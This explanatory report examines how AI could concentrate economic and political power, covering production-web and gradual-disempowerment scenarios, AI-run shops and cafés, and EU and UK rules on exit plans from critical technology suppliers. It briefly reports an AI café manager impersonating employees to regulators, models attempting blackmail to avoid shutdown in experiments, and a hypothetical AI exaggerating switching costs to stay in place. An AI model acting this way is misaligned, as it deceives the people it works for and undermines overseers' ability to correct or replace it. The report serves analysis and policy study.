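In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a quieter version in which elections continue. Parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems from large technology companies, and voters without jobs pick whoever promises the most generous state payments. A few people behind the scenes decide everything else. Hadshar expects this mainly because ordinary people would lose the power to withhold their work. Amazon needs about 1.5 million people and a coup needs soldiers, so today's leaders depend on many others who could refuse. If AI stopped improving now, she would expect only a moderate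 concentration of power, of a kind that has occurred before.

### Companies that stop needing people

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes a hypothetical loss of control in which no company intends harm. Competing technology firms sell software that analyzes a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. When managers find that the software can also direct their staff, they let it. Companies that keep people in charge can't match the prices of automated ones, so nearly all of them automate or close.

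Automated companies in materials, construction, electricity, freight and manufacturing then start to supply one another, until the group needs nothing from outside. Critch and Russell call this group a production web. Each company pursues a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which its software learned by copying human executives. Once the companies no longer need human workers or customers, they can pursue these goals while using up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen.

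| Step in the story | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Managers let software make their decisions | Partly observed: landlords accepted many of RealPage's rents automatically |
| Companies that keep people in charge go out of business | Assumed |
| Automated companies supply one another and need no people | Assumed, with no example so far |
| Auditors cannot follow the companies' decisions | Partly observed, but mostly because companies keep their software secret |
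| People depend on the companies too much to close them | Partly observed: hospitals went unpaid when Change Healthcare failed |

None of these companies needs a large market share, so the concentration index could stay low throughout. Breaking the companies up would not help, because competition between them pushes people out of decision-making. The remedies in the Standard Oil and Google cases would therefore not address this danger.

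Institutions could also stop serving people even if companies did not form a closed web and every AI system did what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the ways people keep institutions serving them today. Some are deliberate, such as voting, striking and boycotting. But people also influence institutions without trying, because governments need taxpayers and companies need workers and customers. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60% of national output, and consumer spending about 70%.

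If AI does the work, a company no longer has to keep its staff content, and households have less money to spend. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. The public would also lose employees as a source of information about companies. For example, former employees told STAT about the pressure to follow naviHealth's algorithm, but a health insurer run entirely by AI would have no former employees to give such accounts.

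Kulveit and colleagues argue that no institution would make up for the failures of the others. For example, voters might want the government to protect jobs, but companies that had grown rich from automation would use their money to influence the government and public opinion. This is Zingales's loop between market power and political power, but with far fewer people able to interrupt it.

The loop has historical support, but the fall in workers' share of income is still an assumption. That share has stayed near 60% for over a century, despite many waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, while AI could replace human thought in nearly all tasks. The outcome might be mild at first, with people getting richer while they decide less and less. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land and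 energy until many could not afford basic goods. A small group of owners might still be in charge then, but Kulveit and colleagues think power could also pass to the AI systems themselves.

### Can an AI run a business yet?

The production web and gradual disempowerment scenarios both depend on companies handing management to AI because it does the job better than people. The most direct evidence on whether AI can manage a business better comes from very small shops.

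In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for payment. The model set prices and managed the stock. It found Dutch specialities a customer wanted, but turned down $100 for a product worth $15, according to The Decoder. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into selling tungsten cubes for almost nothing.

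The project, called Project Vend, did better in its second phase, with newer Claude models, customer-management software and extra machines in New York and London. The Decoder reports that the business became profitable, but that it still ran into legal problems and people could manipulate it. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters from *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded a similar machine to give away its entire stock. Anthropic concluded that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" was still wide.

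Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, is more optimistic. He told Fortune (2026) that he doubted humans could run the vending machine much better than AI. His company has since put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco.

The café opened in mid-April 2026 with an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini, as manager and human baristas making the coffee. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it failed to order bread in time, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. More seriously, Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according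 to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

AP (2026) reported that by May the café had made just over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of its $21,000 budget. Some of the money spent went on setting up, but the café's finances did not improve much afterwards. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's AI usage cost at least as much as the café took in.

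The San Francisco shop has struggled too. In August its AI manager, Luna, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of a policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Andon Labs says memory also caused Mona's odd orders, because the agent loses track of what it has bought once the record no longer fits in the text it can process at once. Developers will probably fix this kind of problem, so these failures are weak evidence of a lasting limit.

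The newest test used the strongest public models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. On 30 November, each model started five online businesses without human help, with $1,000 and a bank account for each business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules, which also banned unsolicited sales messages. All 15 businesses lost money. The totals below come from the results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

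| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first because it spent the least, and a model that did nothing would have ranked higher. Three days is also too short for most new businesses to make a profit, whoever runs them. The test mainly shows that these models can set up a business and take orders unaided, which is more than the first Project Vend shop involved.

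The failures are a reason to worry less about the production web, which requires AI to run whole companies better than people do. They are less reassuring about insurance, because an AI system could decide most of a country's medical claims while people still ran the insurers, hired the staff and ordered supplies.

### What could make the change permanent

One proposed cause is the loss of human skill. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in a skill as soon as they think AI will replace it, which may be years before AI can. If an insurer stops hiring claims staff and a tenth of the remaining staff leave each year, only 35% will be left after ten years, and they may not have decided a claim by themselves for most of that time.

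Skill can also fade in people who stay. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

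That is a large drop for such a short time, and these were experienced doctors. However, the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the centres did many more colonoscopies in the later period, so tiredness or a different mix of patients could explain part of the drop. The study also did not test how quickly the doctors would regain their skill if they stopped using the AI. For reversibility, the speed of recovery matters more than the size of the drop, because a hospital can plan around a skill that comes back in a month.

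Another cause is that AI may make decisions too quickly, or in too complicated a way, for people to check. Sampling makes the volume of decisions less of an obstacle. If an AI system decides 10 million claims a year and a careful review of each takes ten minutes, reviewing them all would take over 900 full-time staff. One person could review a random sample of 10,000 in a year, and that sample would show the share of wrong decisions to within about one percentage point.

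Sampling an AI's decisions fails when harm spreads within minutes. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off American shares before anyone could stop them. Critch and Russell use it as an example of harm for which no single company was responsible. People later reversed the damage. Sampling also fails if nobody can recognise a good decision without the AI's help, as might happen with a schedule for fifty hospitals.

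Owners and officials may also come to depend on the system. Critch and Russell compare this to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up having to protect the trees. A health minister might likewise have to protect an AI system that hospitals could not operate without. In Hadshar's story the dependence goes further, because officials use Apex's AI to decide what to do about Apex. A government could guard against this by also using a competitor's model, as long as it had not let the competitors merge.

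Finally, the AI might resist its own replacement. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites experiments by Anthropic in which models attempted blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the experiments show that the behaviour is possible but are weak evidence of how common it would be in a hospital. An AI might also be able to stay in place without threatening anyone. If a hospital asked its AI to plan the move to a competitor's product, the AI could exaggerate the cost and the danger to patients. The government struggled to rebut similar warnings from Google about splitting its advertising business.

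### Can an AI own property through a company?

An AI with its own money could rent computers and pay people to act for it, which would make it much harder to switch off. American law does not let an AI own anything in its own name. Between 2022 and 2024, Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws that explicitly deny AI legal personhood, the status that allows someone to own property, sign contracts and go to court. The laws also deny it to animals and parts of nature, partly in response to campaigns for the legal rights of rivers and other ecosystems. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors.

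A company is a legal person, and an AI can direct one in practice. Arbel and colleagues point out that Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, requires directors to be human. Those directors could still approve everything the AI proposes. The law professor Shawn Bayern has suggested that a founder could do without human directors by setting up a limited liability company, writing rules that bind it to follow an AI's decisions, and leaving it with no human members. No court seems to have tested this, and many states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days.

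Arbel and colleagues want the law to allow a supervised version, an "algorithmic corporation" that AI systems would run but identifiable humans would have to own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and a public register would record its owners and the digital keys that prove an AI may act for it. Since an AI can do very little without money and computing power, the threat of losing them would give it a reason to obey the law. Sellers of computing power would prefer customers they could sue, so a copy that escaped its owner would struggle to rent computers.

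This could help an authority remove an AI system, because a court could trace the owners and seize the assets. But replacing the AI would leave the corporation in place with its property and contracts, so a hospital that wanted to leave would still have to get out of its contract.

The state laws that deny AI legal personhood have a limited effect, because an insurer can authorize a claims system to refuse claims for a million operations without the system having any rights or property. But the laws do keep some human or ordinary company responsible for the AI, so a court knows whom to order to switch it off.

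### Does concentration have to be permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegating to an AI or depending on it does not prove that people have lost control for good. They may still have the right to overrule the AI, other systems to replace it with, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone who claims that the loss is permanent has to explain why all of these would fail. Even a very long failure to regain control does not prove permanence. By this test, the East India Company's power was temporary, although most of the people it ruled died before it ended.

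None of the scenarios fully shows that an AI-run industry could not be taken back. In the best ending that Critch and Russell describe, people do shut down the production web, so the change is reversible, even though the shutdown brings terrible hardship for decades and possibly famine. Kulveit and colleagues explain well why one institution might fail to rescue another, but they are less convincing about why every country would give in to the same pressures. A large country that kept people in charge could survive for a long time with a poorer economy.

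Hadshar's article gives the most direct reasons for permanence. If AI did all the work and all the fighting, strikes and uprisings would achieve nothing. AI systems could go on pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator died, and if one power ruled the whole world, no foreign rival could overthrow it. But these reasons apply only once nearly all work, including that of the armed forces, has been automated. If one AI system ran a single country's hospitals, nurses could still strike, voters could still remove the government, and staff at foreign hospitals would still know how to work without it.

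Competition between AI developers would help prevent Hadshar's scenario, because Apex needs a lead that nobody can close. Hadshar accepts that the feedback from AI research to better AI may be weak, and that power could then stay spread out. She also notes that people who fear their AI might turn on them would be less willing to use it to seize power. But she argues that AI could advance too quickly for society to adjust in time. Competition would not prevent the production web or gradual disempowerment, because in both scenarios it is why companies hand decisions to AI.

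People would also keep their votes and their property. Hadshar points out that Russia holds elections too, and that a government elected every few years might be too slow to matter if AI changed the economy every few months. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live well on shares in AI companies or payments from the state, but argue that they would still have less and less say in what the economy produces. Property offers some protection. A family that owns its home can refuse any offer from a data centre, so rising land prices would hurt tenants first.

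Critch and Russell think regulation could prevent the scenario they describe. They compare algorithms with food and medicines, which American regulators test and for which shops and pharmacies must keep readable records. If automated companies had to keep records that people could follow, auditors might notice the problem while it was still small. Governments can also act quickly when they want to, as the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June showed. However, Hadshar warns that stronger government control over AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power themselves.

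In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts put the centralisation of power among the five most severe risks, with a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years even if governments and companies took practical steps against it. But a financial loss of over $100 billion, less than a quarter of UnitedHealth's yearly revenue, was enough to count as a catastrophe, so an expert could give that estimate and still expect a full recovery.

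## European rules on banks' and insurers' dependence on shared technology suppliers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and insurers to plan how they would leave a technology supplier before they come to depend on it. The law, published as *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022) in the EU's Official Journal, has applied since January 2025. It covers most financial companies and nearly any digital service they buy on a continuing basis. It was written mainly with cloud computing in mind, but it also applies to an AI system that handles insurance claims.

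### One insurer and its claims system

Suppose an insurer wants to rent an AI system to decide most of its 600,000 claims a year. It must first determine whether claims handling is a critical or important function, meaning one whose failure would seriously harm its finances or service. Claims handling almost certainly qualifies, so DORA's strictest duties apply and the insurer must tell its supervisor about the planned contract.

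Before signing, the insurer assesses concentration by checking whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the insurer already buys other important services from the same company or a closely connected one. It also looks at subcontractors. If the system uses another developer's model and runs on a third company's cloud, the insurer will depend on three companies through one contract. The assessment mainly covers the insurer's own exposure and reveals much less about whether seven competitors already rent the same system, which the insurer may not know.

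The contract must let the insurer inspect the supplier and get its data back in a usable format. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a law firm's copy of the relevant rules, lists the situations in which the contract must also let the insurer leave, including weaknesses in the supplier's security and arrangements that prevent the authorities from supervising the insurer properly. After the contract ends, the supplier has to keep the service running for an adequate transition period, though DORA sets no specific length. The insurer will get its claims records back, but probably not what the supplier's model learned from them, so the next system may perform worse at first.

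The insurer enters the contract in a register of all its technology suppliers, and supervisors can ask to see the register. For a critical service, the insurer also records how hard the supplier would be to replace, whether an exit plan exists, and any alternative supplier it has identified.

The exit plan must show how the insurer would move the service to another supplier or bring it in-house without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming customers. DORA requires the plan to be "sufficiently tested", which can be interpreted in many ways. Managers could simply meet and talk through the steps. A better test would be to run 5,000 old claims through a competing system. If the two systems disagreed on 4% of them, staff could review those 200 claims to see which system was right. At that rate, switching systems would change the answer on 24,000 claims a year.

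Taking the work back is harder. At 20 minutes a claim, 600,000 claims need about 120 full-time staff. If the insurer has kept only 30, the plan works only if the transition period is long enough to hire and train 90 more. A supplier might provide that much time after a dispute about price, but one that has gone bankrupt or lost its systems to hackers may be unable to provide any, whatever the contract says.

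### How European authorities supervise shared suppliers

DORA also gives the EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities some power over technology suppliers themselves, because an insurer can't do much about a supplier that half the industry uses. *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), a notice from the securities authority, ESMA, explains how the three authorities choose which suppliers to supervise. The authorities collected financial companies' registers and assessed each supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in critical functions and how easily customers could replace it. Suppliers could object before the final decision.

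ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 critical suppliers:

- Cloud services: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle
- Consulting and managed technology: Accenture, Capgemini, IBM, Kyndryl, NTT Data and Tata Consultancy Services
- Telecoms and data centres: Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Equinix and InterXion
- Financial data and business software: Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk, and SAP

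The list includes Google and Microsoft, which also sell AI, but no dedicated AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for inclusion in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, though there is no timetable. Their interest makes commercial sense because a cautious bank may prefer a supplier that the authorities already inspect.

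One of the three authorities takes the lead for each supplier. It can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes. It also checks whether customers can move their data and applications elsewhere, which bears on reversibility. A supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. A company with €50 billion in yearly turnover would therefore pay at most about €1.4 million a day and €250 million in total, or 0.5% of its yearly turnover.

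The penalty does not apply to a supplier that ignores a recommendation. The supplier has 60 days to say that it will comply or explain why it will not, and the authority can publicise a refusal. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks and insurers to suspend or end their use of the service.

European authorities also have less power outside the EU, where they can inspect a site only if the supplier agrees and the local authorities don't object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control European regulators will have over cloud providers, even where the list names a European subsidiary. Those regulators could not have stopped the American government from making Anthropic withdraw two models in June, so an exit plan should also cover a supplier that loses permission to provide its service.

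### The British regime

In Britain, the Treasury chooses which suppliers the rules cover, generally on the regulators' recommendation, and the Bank of England and two other regulators oversee them together (FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026)). The first four, from 13 July 2026, were Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026)). None of the nine is a dedicated AI developer, although a parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury in January to include major AI and cloud suppliers.

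British regulators can make and enforce binding rules for these suppliers, according to the government's announcement of the first four suppliers covered, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. These powers are stronger than recommendations, but they cover only particular services to the financial sector, and the Treasury expects the list of suppliers to stay short.

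BlackRock, one of the companies included, is an investment company that also supplies technology to other financial institutions through its Aladdin platform. DORA exempts financial companies that supply technology to other financial companies, according to FinTech Global's *DORA CTPPs explained*. An insurer that rented its own claims AI to half its competitors might therefore escape designation in the EU. Its supervisor would still oversee it as an insurer, but that is different from checking whether its competitors could stop using the AI.

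### Registers, outages and untested plans

In a 2024 trial run with nearly 1,000 financial companies, only 6.5% of the registers passed every data quality check, though many of the failures were minor. By November 2025 the data were good enough for the authorities to draw up their list.

Outside suppliers caused a third of technology failures, according to the European authorities' first annual report on such incidents (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). The remaining two-thirds had other causes, so a bank that takes a service back from a supplier won't necessarily make it more reliable.

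Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites a cloud outage that hit numerous financial firms in October 2025. A fault at Amazon Web Services disrupted websites and apps worldwide, including those of Lloyds Bank, for much of a day. On 18 November, the day the European list came out, a fault at the internet company Cloudflare, which was not on the list, took ChatGPT and many other services offline for several hours. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) says that some suppliers missing from the list arguably meet the criteria, and suggests that the authorities could work through the listed companies to watch those companies' own suppliers more closely.

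These outages provide little evidence about exit plans, because customers mostly waited for the supplier to fix the fault. An exit takes months and makes sense only if the supplier won't recover or has become unacceptable. Supervisors do not seem to have published results from any exit tests. The compliance company Copla argues, in RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms*, that many institutions treat the right to terminate a contract as a workable exit. Copla has an interest in saying so, but the claims example suggests it is right that the two differ. Supervisors are now asking banks about AI agents and about the banks' plans for recovering from cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks*), and this may produce more evidence.

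### When the alternative depends on the same company

An insurer's plan may name a second claims system that uses the same model or cloud as the first. Suppose each system has a 2% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.04%. If half of each system's risk comes from a cloud they share, the chance is about 1%, or 25 times as high.

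DORA's rules on subcontractors should help the insurer discover this, as long as both suppliers disclose what they use. The European Central Bank has recommended that financial institutions map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and arrange fallbacks across several suppliers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. This is good advice for an insurer with real alternatives, but if every good claims system used the same model, the insurer would have to keep either a worse system or more staff in reserve.

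### When every insurer leaves at once

Each insurer may be able to leave a shared supplier even if they could not all leave at once. Suppose eight insurers rent the same claims system, and all their exit plans name the same competitor as the alternative. The competitor can move two insurers at a time, and each move takes six months. A test of any one plan would confirm that the insurer could leave in six months, but moving all eight would take two years.

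If all eight insurers have to leave, the moves take two years. If the old supplier provides a 12-month transition period, four insurers will lose their old system before the new one is ready. They could have people do the work instead, but if each needs 90 more claims staff, they will be looking for 360 at the same time. Hospitals had a smaller version of this problem when many of them tried to replace Change Healthcare at once.

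This also weakens the authorities' strongest power. If a supervisor orders every insurer to stop using a dangerous system, it causes the mass exit that the plans can't handle. DORA tells supervisors to give companies time to carry out their exit plans, but an insurer might then have to keep using the dangerous system for two years.

Supervisors could spot part of the problem in advance because the registers record alternative suppliers. They could count how many insurers list the same alternative and ask that supplier how many new customers it could take on in a year. DORA does not require insurers to rehearse leaving a supplier at the same time. If a supplier failed financially, an administrator could keep its system running while insurers left one at a time, much as authorities keep a failed bank open while they transfer its accounts. Keeping the system running would not help if the system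 itself was making harmful decisions.

### The cost of being ready to leave

Financial companies complain that the rules are too detailed. While regulators were drafting the detailed requirements, the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, which represents large banks, argued that companies should not have to register services supplied within their own group (AFME's *Position paper level 2 deliverables for ESA joint committee on DORA*). The Brussels Times' *EU assesses crypto and cyber resilience laws amid calls for improvement* (2026) reports that stakeholders asked for changes to make the law more practical at a meeting with the European Commission in October 2026.

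In the EU, critical suppliers pay fees for their supervision, which they may pass on to customers. British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover their supervision costs (Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026).

A tested plan can recover part of its cost by making it cheaper to switch suppliers. Suppose it reduces the cost of leaving from €10 million to €4 million. By the switching rule with a 10% discount rate, the most the supplier could overcharge falls from €1 million a year to €400,000, a saving of up to €600,000. If keeping the plan ready costs €300,000 a year, it could be worthwhile even if the supplier never fails. For an insurer a tenth of the size, the saving might be only €60,000 while the upkeep could be nearly as high, so the objection on cost is much stronger for small insurers. DORA allows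 for this to some extent by adjusting its requirements to a company's size and risk, and it exempts the very smallest insurers.

### No limit on market share, and no hospitals

DORA does not stop one supplier from serving every insurer in Europe. Its drafters considered strict caps on exposure to suppliers but rejected them. The authorities check whether a critical service is resilient. They do not assess whether its price is fair or its owner has too much political influence, so a supplier with 80% of the market could pass every inspection and still raise its prices.

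DORA does not cover hospitals. Other EU laws require many hospitals to manage cybersecurity risks from their suppliers, but do not require an exit plan for each important contract or create a system like DORA's for overseeing shared suppliers. If one AI system decided claims for most insurers and scheduled operations for most hospitals, each of those insurers would need a tested plan for replacing it, but the hospitals would not be legally required to have one.
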